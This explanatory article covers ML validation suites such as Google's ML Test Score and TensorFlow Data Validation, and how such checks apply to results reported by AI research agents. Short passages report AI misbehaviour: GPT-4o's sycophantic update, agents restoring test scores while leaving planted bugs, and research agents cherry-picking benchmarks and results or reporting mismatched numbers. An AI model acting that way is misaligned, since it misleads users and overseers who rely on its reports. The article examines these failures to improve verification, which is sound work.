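# Data and Model Validation Suites in Machine Learning, and Their Use in Checking AI-Run Research

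## What production checks test and what a research result needs

A machine learning model is a program that gets its behavior from data. Engineers collect examples of a task with the right answers, or labels, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers come close to the labels. A spam filter, for example, is trained on emails that people have marked as spam or ordinary mail. Companies that build such models into products also write programs to check the data, the training code and the finished model. A collection of these programs is called a validation suite. Engineers run it mainly to find faults that make the results wrong without stopping the software.

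A newer use for such checks is testing the work of AI research agents, which plan experiments, write and run the code, and report the results. An agent can produce a tidy paper whose main number is wrong, and the reader, much like the engineer, has no crash to signal the error. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), identifies whether anyone can verify these agents' claims as the open question. How much the product checks can help depends on what engineers designed them to do.

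### How a production pipeline works

A model in production (live use) is one part of a larger system. Zinkevich's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to Google's engineering practice, calls everything around the learning algorithm the "pipeline": gathering data from the product, writing it into training files, training models and exporting them to production.

For example, a social media app might use a model to rank the posts in a feed. The app records which posts each person saw and which ones they opened. The label is whether the person opened the post. Feature code turns these records into features, the inputs the model uses to predict, such as the age of a post or whether the person's sound was off. Training produces a model from the features and labels, and validation measures it on examples not used in training. If the model does well enough, it goes into serving, where it receives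 the features of new posts and predicts the chance that a person will open each one. The pipeline logs the features and predictions for use in the next round of training.

*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes how jobs at Meta retrain each model every several hours or days on the newest data. The new version replaces the old one if it performs well on a small hold-out set. A model retrained this way can learn from faulty data. Suppose a new release of the app breaks the sound. The audio features become wrong for everyone who updated, and the ranking gets worse. The next retraining uses those wrong values. The hold-out examples probably contain them too, so the damaged model passes validation. When engineers repair the sound, performance drops again because the model has adapted to the broken features.

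*Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Xin, Miao and colleagues, 2021) studied 3,000 pipelines at Google that trained more than 450,000 models over four months. Pipelines updated their models seven times a day on average, though most trained about one model a day, and only one retraining in four ended in deployment. Training used less than a third of the computation, while analyzing and validating data and models used about 35%. Only about half of the pipelines contained the steps that block a model when its data have errors or its scores are too low. All 3,000 had deployed at least one model, so pipelines without those steps were also supplying models to live products.

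### Why ordinary software tests miss many of the faults

A programmer testing a tax calculator knows in advance that a 20% tax on a price of 100 must be 20. Nobody can write down the right ranking for every feed, which is why the company trained a model. According to the literature review *Scalability and Maintainability Challenges and Solutions in Machine Learning* (2025), testing methods that depend on expected outputs often do not apply to machine learning because there are too many possible inputs and the behavior is too hard to predict. *The ML Test Score*, a Google rubric of 28 tests by Breck, Cai and colleagues, compares training to compilation, the step that turns source code into a working program. In training, the source is both the code and the data, so a mistake in the data is a mistake in the program, and someone who reviews only the code will not see it.

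Many such mistakes are silent errors, which give a wrong result without a crash or an error message. Zinkevich describes a data table at Google Play, Google's app store, that had not been updated for six months. Refreshing that table alone raised the app install rate by 2%. He explains that a model with stale data keeps behaving reasonably well and decays slowly, so the problem doesn't show up as a failure on any single day.

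To test for a silent error, an engineer needs an oracle, a rule that separates right output from wrong. Oracles that work across many contexts are rare. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) sorts silent bugs in deep learning libraries, the shared code that neural networks run on, into nine categories. Eight of these have no general oracle, so testers must design one for each context.

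Careful review and testing can miss a serious bug. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one in Claude Code, its programming agent. In March 2026 engineers changed the software so that a session idle for more than an hour would drop its older reasoning once, to cut the cost of resuming. Instead, the software dropped reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. User complaints were at first hard to tell from normal variation in feedback, and the engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The model had not changed, and the bug was in the software around it, where ordinary tests should work best.

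A good score is also weak evidence that code is correct. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) planted bugs in working machine learning projects and asked AI agents to repair them. With ten bugs in each of 22 projects, Claude Opus 5.5 restored the test score to 92% of its bug-free value on average, but fully repaired only three projects. It often restored the score while leaving some of the planted bugs in place.

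### Schema, skew, drift and shift

The first defense against bad data is usually a schema, a list of rules for each field of a dataset that a program can check. Breck and colleagues give the example of an adult's height, which surely lies between one and ten feet. This rule catches a height of 170 that someone entered in centimeters, but not a height of 5.2 that should have been 6.2.

Training-serving skew is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it receives in use. It arises easily because teams often write the feature code twice, once for training and once for serving. If the training code computes a customer's average purchase in dollars and the serving code computes it in cents, both programs run without errors but the predictions are unreliable. Zinkevich uses the term more broadly, for any gap between training and serving performance, and lists changes in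 the data over time and feedback loops as other causes.

A change in the data from one period or batch to the next is called drift. If a shop sells mostly shoes in October and mostly toys in December, its customer reviews will drift even without a bug.

Dataset shift is the general statistical term for two datasets that come from different distributions. For a classifier, a model that sorts items into classes, *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) states the definition exactly. Let X stand for the features of an example and Y for its label, let P be the joint distribution behind the training data, and let Q be the one behind the test data. Dataset shift means that

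P(X, Y) ≠ Q(X, Y).

The joint distribution covers labels as well as text. Two datasets can contain the same kinds of reviews in the same proportions and still differ if one team of labelers marks "It does the job" as neutral and another marks it as positive. A check of the text alone would miss this difference.

### A system that runs every day and an experiment that ends in a claim

The team running a pipeline can compare today's data with earlier data. If the share of missing values in a field has stayed near 2% for months and jumps to 30% one day, an engineer can investigate without knowing the ideal share. The team also gets new evidence every day and can undo a release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. The update had looked good in offline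 evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. The problem was clear two days after the full release, and fully restoring the previous version then took about 24 hours.

An experiment usually has no earlier run to compare against. A researcher or an agent trains a new method and a baseline, which is an existing or simpler method to compare it with. For a model that judges the tone of a text, the baseline might be a program that counts favorable and unfavorable words. Each method runs, perhaps only once, and the difference between their scores becomes a claim. Authors can correct a false claim later, but by then other people may have built on it, with no dashboard to alert them to the error.

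A production check tests whether a system still works, while a check on a research result tests whether the evidence supports the claim. The difference is clearest when a number looks healthy. If a ranking model holds its usual accuracy, an engineer can often leave it alone for the day, but a reader who sees a gain of two points still has to find out whether it came from the change that the author credits. Breck and colleagues draw the same distinction when they describe a system that scores zero on their rubric as "more of a research project than a productionized system". *From Prose to Properties* (2026), which applies software-style tests to research claims, warns that a passing verdict does not certify a claim, and that replaying stored evidence checks a recorded computation without rerunning the experiment.

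Chance is a bigger problem for someone with one training run than for someone with a year of them. A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the model's starting values and the order of the examples. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, trained the same language model on 13 tasks with five seeds each. The standard deviation of its accuracy across seeds was 0.07 points on one task and 18 points on another. The accuracy from one run is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows how much accuracy varies between runs.

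The reader also needs provenance, the record of which run, data and code produced a reported number. For an accuracy figure, it is enough to identify the training run, the data file and the version of the code. Xin and colleagues explain that Google's pipelines keep this record automatically, as a graph that links every run to its inputs and outputs. Research agents often leave much less behind. Of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues classified, 83% came with code, but only 38% came with the seeds or execution traces that a person would need to reproduce a run. Finding the number somewhere in an agent's files is not enough either. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of nine agents, reports that the number may belong to a different result.

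### The review example

The following experiment is invented. It serves as the worked case, under the name "review example", wherever a check needs one.

An AI research agent trains a classifier to sort customer reviews as negative, neutral or positive. It divides 20,000 labeled reviews into a training set, a validation set for choices made during development, and a test set for the final measurement. It then adds a filter meant to remove unhelpful reviews from the training set, and trains again. The agent reports that filtering raises test accuracy by two points.

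| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Training, validation and test reviews | 16,000, 2,000 and 2,000 |
| Test accuracy of the baseline, without filtering | 84.0%, or 1,680 reviews right (one run) |
| Test accuracy with filtering | 86.0%, or 1,720 reviews right (one run) |
| Published accuracy of the same baseline | 87.0% |
| Standard deviation across repeated runs of either method | 0.9 points |

The agent did not measure the last figure, and could not have measured it from one run per method. The claim depends entirely on a net difference of 40 reviews.

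Some of the ways in which such a claim can fail are already familiar. Luo and colleagues, whose findings *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) summarizes, examined two AI research systems and found favorable choices of benchmark, overlap between training and evaluation data, misuse of metrics, and selection of results after the fact. They needed the logs and code to detect these problems. For the review example the possibilities include the following:

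- Copies of some test reviews may sit in the training set, so that the classifier has memorized part of the answer.
- The filter may have changed the test set as well, and the second accuracy may then come from easier reviews.
- The labels may be wrong, for instance because the code that loads them swaps neutral and positive in some files.
- The filter may do nothing, or something other than what the agent describes.
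- Something else may have changed between the two runs, such as the length of training.
- The difference may be chance.
- The baseline may be faulty. It scores three points below its published figure, and the filter may only make up for a bug or a poor setting. The published figure may also come from a different test set.
- The agent may have tried many filters and reported the one with the best test accuracy.
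- Overall accuracy may have risen while the classifier got worse at one class, perhaps the neutral reviews.
- The 86.0% may belong to another run, to the validation set or to an earlier version of the code.
- The gain may be real on these reviews and absent on reviews of other products or from a later year.

Several of these can be true at once, and one can hide another. If a leak of test reviews added three points to the filtered run and a bug took one away, the result would also be a gain of two.

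## Google's ML Test Score

Breck and colleagues published the ML Test Score in 2017 to help engineers judge how thoroughly they test a machine learning system and decide which tests to add next. They drew its 28 tests from systems that Google had run for years, such as its ad click predictor. The tests are meant mainly for models that retrain continuously on new data and answer requests with very little delay. The rubric leaves out general software practices, such as good unit test coverage, though teams still need them.

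### The 28 tests

Each test is a statement that should be true of the system. Engineers check it as often as they can and fix the system if the statement is false. The tests form four groups of seven:

| | Data | Model | Infrastructure | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A schema records what features should look like | Colleagues review the model code, and a repository stores it | Training is reproducible | The team hears of changes in systems it depends on |
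| 2 | Every feature helps | Offline scores track the effect on users | Model code has unit tests | Inputs match the schema |
| 3 | No feature costs too much | Hyperparameters are well tuned | One test runs the whole pipeline | Training and serving compute the same feature values |
| 4 | Features obey the project's rules | The effect of a model's age is known | A quality check comes before serving | Models are not too old |
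| 5 | The pipeline protects privacy | A simpler model is not better | Engineers can follow one example step by step | No invalid numbers appear |
| 6 | New features are quick to add | Quality is sufficient on important slices | Each model starts with a canary | Speed and memory use have not worsened |
| 7 | Feature code has tests | The team has tested for inclusion | Rollback is quick and safe | Predictions on live data have not worsened |

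Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose before training, such as the size of each learning step. A slice is a part of the data, such as the records for users in one country. A canary is a trial release to a small share of live traffic.

The slice test is meant to catch failures that an average can hide. Overall accuracy may rise by 1% while accuracy for one country drops by half, often because some of the training data went missing or arrived late. Breck and colleagues also suggest checking whether offline scores predict the effect on users by giving a small group of them a deliberately worse model. If those users behave no differently, a better offline score may not mean a better product.

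Feature code needs its own tests because a bug that distorts both the training and the test data may be almost impossible to detect afterwards.

Some of the 28 tests concern how well a team can respond to change or failure. A highly efficient team can take a new feature from idea to production in one or two months, and engineers should practice rolling back a model before they have to do it in an emergency. These abilities matter for a product that must keep running, but they don't show whether a single accuracy figure is correct.

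### Tests of the training code

Training is slow and expensive, so engineers want to find coding mistakes before a long run starts. Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeats one small step many times. In each step, the program runs some examples through the model and computes the loss, which measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the loss.

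Breck and colleagues recommend a unit test that generates random input data and trains for a single step. This step runs the main parts of the training code, even though the model learns nothing useful from random data. If one layer produces 200 numbers per word and the next expects 300, the program fails within seconds. In their experience, this test catches many common mistakes in using machine learning libraries.

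Code can complete a training step and still compute the wrong thing. A slightly longer test trains the model for a few steps and checks that the loss falls. Another test deliberately makes the model overfit. Overfitting normally means that a model has memorized its training examples and does badly on new ones, but a working model should easily memorize a handful of examples. In the review example, an engineer could train the classifier on only 30 reviews and expect it to get them all right. If it still gets only 12 right after training, the code may be feeding it blank text or failing to update its weights.

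These tests need no earlier run for comparison, so they suit a one-off experiment as well as a product. They would still miss several of the possible faults in the review example. If the loading code swaps neutral and positive, the classifier can memorize the swapped labels as easily as the correct ones. Copies of test reviews in the training set would not affect whether these tests pass either.

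A good score does not prove that the code is correct, so Breck and colleagues also suggest checking individual parts of the computation. For instance, in a network that reads text word by word, a test can confirm that a certain component runs exactly once per word.

"The ML Test Score" advises against "golden tests", which partly train a model and compare the result with one stored from an earlier run. Suppose the stored loss after 100 steps is 0.412 and today's run gives 0.409. The difference may come from a bug, a deliberate improvement or chance, and engineers can't tell which from the number alone. When this keeps happening, they often start to overwrite the stored value without looking for the cause, and a result produced by a real bug can then become the new standard.

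Comparing two trained models does make sense when an engineer rewrites feature code to run faster and training is fully deterministic, because the old and new code should then produce identical models.

### How the tests become a score

A test earns half a point if someone runs it by hand, then documents and shares the results. It earns a full point if a system runs it automatically and repeatedly. Each of the four groups can reach seven points, and the final score is the lowest group total. Tests earn points for being run, whether or not they pass, so a reader needs the test results to learn anything about the model.

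| Score | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 0 | A research project more than a production system |
| Above 0, up to 1 | Some testing, but possibly serious holes in reliability |
| Above 1, up to 2 | A first pass at the basics, perhaps in need of more investment |
| Above 2, up to 3 | Reasonably tested, with room for more automation |
| Above 3, up to 5 | Strong automated testing and monitoring, suitable for mission-critical systems |
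| Above 5 | Exceptional automated testing and monitoring |

*What's your ML Test Score?*, an earlier workshop version by Breck, Cai and colleagues, gave one point for a manual run and two for an automated one. Its top band started at 12, and no band covered a score of 11. The 2017 version halved the points and closed that gap. It also added the advice on one-step training, deliberate overfitting and golden tests.

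Take an invented team that runs a feed-ranking model:

| Group | Automated tests | Manual tests | Tests not run | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Model | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Infrastructure | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Monitoring | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1.5 |

The final score is 1.5, in the band for a first pass at the basics. The average of the four groups is about 3.6, which would have put the system in the band for mission-critical use. Automating all seven data tests would add two points to the data group but leave the final score at 1.5. Automating two of the missing monitoring tests would also add two points to its group, and would raise the final score to 3.5.

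Breck and colleagues chose the minimum because they considered all four areas important. They acknowledged that an engineer's work may leave the final score unchanged and did not know how this would affect adoption.

Using the minimum group score exposes a neglected group but can miss a single neglected test. A team could automate six tests in every group, never compare its training features with its serving features, and still score 6, which counts as exceptional testing under the rubric.

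All 28 tests carry the same weight. Breck and colleagues explain that the importance of each test varies with a team's priorities, and that any test a team chooses to add should raise its score. An added test always raises the sum for its group, but it may not raise the final score, which is the minimum of the group sums.

With equal weights, teams may also be tempted to start with the easiest tests. *BetterBench* (2024), a checklist for AI benchmarks, says developers could game its equally weighted criteria by meeting the easiest ones first. *From Medical Records to AI-Ready Datasets*, a guide for clinical researchers, also uses equal weights, because there is no evidence yet for better ones. It separately lists blocking faults, such as information from the future leaking into the data, that a high total score cannot offset.

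*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) combines both ideas in an index for AI agents. The index takes the geometric mean of four scores, which a low score pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. For the feed-ranking team, the geometric mean would be about 3.3, much closer to the average than to the minimum. A serious defect, such as a critical safety failure, then caps the index below the level needed for release.

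### Interviews with 36 teams at Google

Breck and colleagues used the rubric in structured interviews with 36 teams across Google. Even though the company valued testing, no test was used by more than 80% of the teams, but most tests earned at least some points at half or more of them.

The questions led teams to discover problems. One team found that a thousand-line file, which created its model's input features, had no tests. Another realized that it would not notice if its worldwide service gave poor predictions in a single country. A speech team was confident that its system could not be biased because it handled only sound waves as lists of numbers. When the interviewers asked whether it had checked performance on African American Vernacular English, the team agreed that it had something to address.

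Several teams relied on other teams to find their errors. Some expected the larger service that supplied their features to catch any data problem, although that service's requirements might differ from their own. Others expected engineers downstream to notice bad predictions, although a small system's errors can go unnoticed in the noise of a larger one.

Few teams tested the whole pipeline, and those that tried often covered serving but left out training, which was usually a loose set of scripts and manual steps. Canary releases were common, mostly because existing release tools made them easy. One team without such tools tried one once and found it so painful that they would never do it again. Canary releases also reveal mistakes long after the engineering decisions that caused them.

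Breck and colleagues call the comparison of training and serving features perhaps the most important test and the least implemented. Differences between the two had caused production problems for many teams, but the test is hard to build. They expected shared software to help more than urging teams to test. A hypothetical system that used TFX, Google's pipeline platform, with its standard recommendations scored as "reasonably tested", but they had not yet measured any real TFX system.

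Teams that worked only with images or audio complained that many of the data tests did not apply to them. A rule about the range of a feature is of little use when the feature is one pixel among millions. Breck and colleagues reply that people can still inspect the raw data and may find, for example, that all the pictures of one class share the same background. They concede that the rubric also had no test for rules used to label training data. One team had no affordable labels, so it wrote a simple set of rules and trained a model on their output. Human raters preferred the model to the rules.

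### Whether a higher score means fewer failures

There is little direct evidence that systems with higher scores fail less often. Breck and colleagues calibrated the bands against a number of Google's own systems and report that the results generally agreed with "other qualitative perceptions of those systems", but they do not compare failure rates between high-scoring and low-scoring systems. A test's use by many teams shows that engineers find it worth the effort, which is weaker than evidence that it prevents failures.

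Google modeled the ML Test Score on Test Certified, an earlier internal program with five levels of testing practice. According to Google's *Testing Overview*, an internal dashboard displayed every team's level, and teams soon competed to reach higher ones. The program helped more than 1,500 projects improve their testing culture. In 2015 Google replaced it with an automated approach, and a later tool, Project Health, continuously collects dozens of measurements on each project. Test Certified is good evidence that a visible score changes what engineers do, but again there is no count of failures.

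Some failures in production systems also have causes outside the rubric's subject. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) examined the outages of one of Google's largest and oldest machine learning pipelines. Most had more to do with running a system across many computers than with machine learning. *Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021) reports that 30% of the outages in that study were inherent to machine learning and 40% to distributed systems. Canaries and rollbacks help with both kinds. The figures cover only failures that somebody noticed and investigated, so they probably undercount silent errors.

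The nearest thing to a validation comes from Booking.com and a different score. Castelli, Chouliaras and Goldenberg (2025), in *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality*, rate each system on a list of attributes. An attribute counts 0 if its requirement is fully met, 1 for a small gap and 2 for a large one. With N attributes and gaps g, the score is

Q = 100 × (1 − (sum of all g) / 2N).

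A system with 25 attributes, five large gaps and five small ones would score 70. After the company introduced the framework, scores rose steadily. The business impact of older systems with low scores declined constantly, while high-scoring systems kept theirs.

That pattern does not show that better testing caused the better results. Teams with several machine learning specialists scored higher, and their skill may explain both the scores and the results. The score also includes business results, since two of its requirements are an experiment showing that the system works and earnings that exceed its costs. A system that loses its value can therefore lose points for that reason alone.

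The case studies from Booking.com are more persuasive evidence for particular tests in Google's rubric, namely the comparison with a simpler model and the checks on a model's age and dependencies. Engineers compared production models that had no retraining schedule with simple baselines, and in most cases the baseline did at least as well, although all of these models had beaten a baseline when they were new. Another model, which recommended departure airports, began to suggest the most popular airport in its data after a data source failed. Three teams shared responsibility for the model, and a later review found that gaps in its tests and monitoring had delayed discovery of the problem.

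A long list of tests can give less assurance than it seems to, because the tests may miss the same faults. Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, calculates the effect for a company that releases a model only if it passes every test. Suppose there are 1,000 flawed candidates and 10 good ones, and a flawed model has a 30% chance of passing each test while a good one has a 95% chance. If there are eight tests and they are independent, about 0.07 flawed models (1,000 × 0.3⁸) and 6.6 good ones (10 × 0.95⁸) pass them all on average, so 99% of the released models are good.

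If the tests tend to err together, the company needs many more of them. At a correlation of 0.3 between the tests' underlying scores, reaching the same 99% takes 74 tests. At 0.5 it takes 5,182, and fewer than one good model in ten passes. These numbers are calculated from assumed error rates, not measured on real pipelines, but the tests in Google's rubric can also err together. The slice test, the comparison with a simpler model and the quality check before serving can all miss a fault in the labels, because they may all use the same labels.

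### Versions for language models

Other writers have recommended using the rubric unchanged. *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML* (2020), for example, suggests it as a scorecard for the stage at which engineers connect a model to a product. Later writers have mostly built new lists for language models. *A State-of-the-practice Release-readiness Checklist for Generative AI-based Software Products* (Patel, Boucher and colleagues, 2024) starts from the view that Google's 28 tests address traditional machine learning. It reviews 65 blog posts, talks and similar sources from 44 organizations and identifies 31 challenges, of which reliability was the most discussed.

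Their checklist has items that Google's rubric lacks, such as retesting all prompts after switching to a new underlying model, because instructions written for the old model may stop working. The checklist has no score, and its counts show how often companies write about a problem, which may differ from how often they have it. Castelli and colleagues also adjusted their framework for generative AI. A company that uses a model trained elsewhere may have no training data to refresh, so they expect it to update its evaluation data instead.

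Scoring reappeared in two papers from 2026. *Prompt Readiness Levels (PRL)* (Guinard, 2026) proposes a score for prompts, with minimum thresholds so that strength in one area cannot hide weakness in another. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes an automated gate for an assistant used in marketing. To pass, a new version must reach a threshold on each of five measures, including task success, safety and the share of answers that cite evidence where they should.

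Over 38 test runs, the gate marked two versions as bad enough to roll back. Both had failed to cite evidence, and the gate would have approved them if it had not checked for that. But the main confirmation that these versions were bad came from the gate's own measurements, so the study cannot show how many failures users would have encountered.

Bousetouane, who works for the company behind the agent index, checks whether low scores predict failures and finds that they do to some extent. The failures occurred in test scenarios that the index had not used and that were built with the same company's software, rather than in live use. *ProdPilot* (2026) comes closer to real outcomes by learning from 684 actual software deployments, but it estimates whether a project will deploy, not whether its results are right.

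A readiness score can also vary by chance. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) reports scores for language models that answer using retrieved documents. On one dataset, with the same settings, GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.860 with one seed and 0.818 with another. With the first seed, the scores of the three models compared were within 0.023 of each other, so a different seed could have changed their order.

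## Google's schema-based data validation

Under Google's rubric, teams should keep a schema and compare their training features with their serving features. Google wrote one system that runs both tests for its product teams. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes the system, which hundreds of teams used to check several petabytes of data a day. Google released a free version, TensorFlow Data Validation, in September 2018. *Introducing TensorFlow Data Validation* (Mewald and Polyzotis, 2018) explains that production data are too large for people to inspect and often arrive continuously, in big chunks.

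### A feature stuck at -1

The system's designers illustrate the problem with an outage at Google. A model was retrained every day on the previous day's queries and their labels. One of its features was a whole number that the serving code requested from another system. When a bug made this request fail for some queries, the code passed the error value -1 to the model as if it were the real number.

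The software kept running because -1 is a valid integer. As in the earlier example of the app with broken sound, each new model then learned from the faulty values, and predictions for the affected queries got worse.

The engineers responsible for a model often don't own the code that produces its data. Colyer notes in *Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems* that they can see a bug in that code only through its side effects, such as -1 becoming more common in one slice of the data.

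### From statistics to an alert

The system first computes statistics for each field in a batch of data, such as the share of missing values, the smallest and largest numbers, and how often each category occurs. A tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, demonstrates the remaining steps on a public dataset of Chicago taxi trips.

The library infers a first version of the schema from the statistics. The schema records each field's type, whether every trip must have a value for it and, for some categorical fields, which values are allowed. The payment type, for instance, must be present in every trip and be one of six values, including "Cash" and "Credit Card".

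An engineer then edits the schema, which TensorFlow's guide strongly advises because the engineer may know things about the data that the library has missed. Some edits record exceptions. In the tutorial, the label is the tip, which must be in the training data but cannot be in the serving data, so the engineer marks that field as absent in serving. Google expects teams to review and version the finished schema like source code.

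When a new batch arrives, the validator compares its statistics with the schema and raises an alert for each mismatch. In the taxi data, it reports that fewer than 1% of the values for payment type are "Prcard", which is not on the list. The engineer has to decide whether the data or the schema is wrong. The engineer should repair the data before training if "Prcard" is an error, or add it to the list if it is a real payment type.

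### How an inferred schema can accept a fault

A schema inferred from a dataset treats almost anything in that dataset as correct. For example, the taxi schema's list of companies includes both "3201 - C&D Cab Co Inc" and "3201 - CID Cab Co Inc", which are probably two spellings of one name. The field for the pickup's census tract is empty in every training example, so the schema does not require any values there, and the data would pass even if a bug had emptied the field.

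The inferred rules are also loose. They require the month of a trip to be an integer but would accept 13, and they allow negative fares. According to TensorFlow's guide, the library is deliberately conservative so that the schema does not fit one dataset too closely. This avoids some false alarms but lets more errors through. In Google's outage, a rule requiring the feature to be an integer would have accepted -1. An engineer who knew that the feature could never be negative would have had to add a minimum of zero by hand.

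Alerts can also go away without anyone correcting an error. In the tutorial, the engineer adds "Prcard" to the allowed payment types, although the list already contains "Pcard". The tutorial does not establish whether "Prcard" is a different kind of card or a misspelling. Some new company names also raise an alert, which the engineer clears by requiring only 90% of the values to come from the list. The next check passes without any change to the data, and the tutorial describes the training and evaluation data as consistent.

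In a product, a schema inferred from faulty data still has some use. If the list of companies contains two spellings of a name, a third spelling can still raise an alert when it appears in a later batch. An experiment that loads one dataset once has no later batch, and a schema inferred from that dataset accepts any faults in it.

### Three kinds of skew

Some faults only show up when engineers compare two sets of data. Zinkevich and colleagues distinguish three kinds of skew between training and serving.

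**Feature skew** means that the same example has one value for a feature in serving and another in training. A common cause is "time travel". Suppose a model predicts whether a person will click on an ad, and one feature is the number of clicks the ad has received so far. The count is 40 when the person sees the ad, but 55 when the training code queries the same database two days later. The training example now contains information from after the prediction, possibly including the click that the model was supposed to predict.

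**Distribution skew** means that the values in a batch of training data follow a different distribution from those in serving, even though each value may be correct. For instance, a bug in the code that samples yesterday's queries might leave out most of those made at night.

**Scoring/serving skew** arises when the model scores more items than users see. A video app might score 100 videos and show only the top ten. The other 90 cannot receive clicks, even if the user would have liked them. If the training data label these videos as unwanted, the next model learns partly from the previous model's rankings.

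To find feature skew, Google's serving system logs a sample of the data the model received. The validator then performs a key-join, using an identifier to match each logged example with the same example in the training data, and compares each pair one feature at a time. For the ad, it would find 40 on one side and 55 on the other. The free library also has a tool for detecting feature skew, according to TensorFlow's *Module* reference page.

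The key-join can find errors that leave every summary statistic unchanged. If a bug gives each customer the age of the next customer in the file, the average age and the share of each age stay the same, but most of the matched pairs differ. The join cannot detect the missing night queries, because every query that reached the training data matches its log entry. To detect distribution skew, the system has to compare the two batches as a whole.

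Neither comparison solves scoring/serving skew. The logs cannot show whether a user would have clicked on a video that never appeared on the screen.

### Measuring how far two datasets differ

Training and serving data always differ a little, so the system needs a measure of how much difference is too much. Statistical tests can be too sensitive for this purpose. Zinkevich and colleagues tried the chi-squared test, which checks whether two sets of counts differ by more than chance would explain. They replaced 10,000 of 100 million data points and ran the test at the 1% level, and it raised an alarm in 7 of 10 trials, compared with the roughly 1 in 100 expected if nothing had changed.

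These alarms were correct, since the data had changed, but the change affected only one data point in 10,000, which would rarely matter to a model. The test detected it because the dataset was so large. With enough data, a test of this kind can detect almost any difference, however unimportant. For example, if a value makes up 1% of the data, its share typically varies by about 0.1 percentage points between random samples of 10,000 data points, but by only about 0.001 percentage points between samples of 100 million. A change of 0.01 percentage points is a tenth of the usual variation in the smaller samples and ten times the usual variation in the larger ones.

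Common distance measures had a different drawback. Product teams found it hard to understand what a given Kullback-Leibler divergence or cosine similarity meant, and so did not know where to set the alarm. Google settled on the largest change in the probability of any single value. If p and q are the two distributions, and pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of value i in each, the distance is

d(p, q) = maxᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

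In the chi-squared experiment, replacing 10,000 of the 100,000,000 points can change the share of any value by at most 0.0001. A team that allows changes of up to 0.01, or one percentage point, would get no alert.

An engineer can set this limit without any statistics, and each alert shows which value changed most. In an example from TensorFlow's guide, an alert about payment types shows a distance of 0.0436 with "Cash" as the value responsible, which means the share of cash payments differed by about 4.4 percentage points between the training and serving data. In Google's outage, an alert of this kind would have shown -1 as the value that changed most.

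A rare value can disappear without pushing the distance over its limit. Suppose disputed payments make up 0.5% of the taxi trips and a bug removes them all. The distance could be as low as 0.005, half the usual limit in the example above, even though the model will no longer receive any disputed trips. The schema's list of allowed values doesn't catch this either, because it doesn't require any of those values to appear.

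Many small changes can also add up to a large one. If a field has 200 values, each making up 0.5% of the data, and 100 of them vanish while the others double their share, the values that made up half of the original data are gone. But no share has changed by more than 0.5 percentage points, so the distance is again 0.005.

A fault that affects few users can stay below the limit in the same way. If a country sends 0.8% of all queries and a feature becomes -1 for every one of them, the overall share of -1 rises by at most 0.8 percentage points. The library can also compute statistics for each country separately, which would make the fault obvious.

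According to TensorFlow's *validate statistics* page, an engineer who wants any of these comparisons has to supply a second set of statistics and specify the comparison in the schema. Inferring a schema does not run them automatically. The free library applies the largest-change distance only to categorical data, and offers the Jensen-Shannon divergence for numeric data.

### Random tests of the training code

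A schema can also help test the code that uses the data. Training code often contains undocumented assumptions. For example, it may take the logarithm of a feature, which works only for positive numbers, while the schema requires only a whole number. The code then fails when the feature is zero, even though the schema allows that value.

Google's system looks for such problems with fuzz testing, which means running a program on random inputs to make it fail. It generates artificial examples that satisfy the schema and runs the training code on them for a few steps. In the logarithm example, some of the generated numbers will be zero or negative, and the test will fail. The engineer can then correct the code, or add a rule to the schema if the feature is always positive. A few hundred random examples were often enough to trigger common errors. Google added the test to the standard templates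 of its machine learning platform.

The rubric's one-step training test also uses random data. Generating the data from a schema has the advantage of covering what the team has declared possible, including cases that its current dataset may not contain. In the review example, the schema might require only that each review is text. An empty review satisfies that rule, but a filter that divides the number of exclamation marks by the number of words would fail on it.

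Google ran this test more than 80,000 times, and 6% of the runs found an error. Each failure means the code and the schema are inconsistent, but an engineer has to work out which one to change. Some of the failing inputs may never occur in real data.

### What the deployment figures show

Zinkevich and colleagues studied more than 700 pipelines at Google. Most teams made only a few edits to their schemas after the system had generated the first version. Over 30 days, the most common alerts were these:

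| Alert | Pipelines with the alert | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The data contain a field that is not in the schema | 10% | 65% |
| A category has a value that is not on the list | 6% | 66% |
| A field in the schema is missing from the data | 6% | 53% |
| Too few examples have a value for a field | 3% | 82% |

Teams resolved most of the alerts, which suggests they found them worth some attention. But a team can resolve an alert by repairing the data or by changing the schema, and the figures do not separate the two. For example, a new field may be a deliberate addition that needs only a new line in the schema. The fix rates therefore do not show what share of alerts revealed real errors.

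The figures also leave out the errors that raised no alert. The small number of edits could mean that the inferred schemas were good, or that busy teams accepted them without much thought. To measure how many errors the system misses, researchers would have to plant known faults in the data and count how many it finds.

The best evidence of a benefit comes from Google Play. Its app recommendations team used the system and found that a few features were always present in the training data but always missing from the serving logs. In an online experiment, removing this skew raised the app install rate on the store's main page by 2%. The experiment compared users with and without the fix, so the gain is unlikely to come from something else that changed at the same time.

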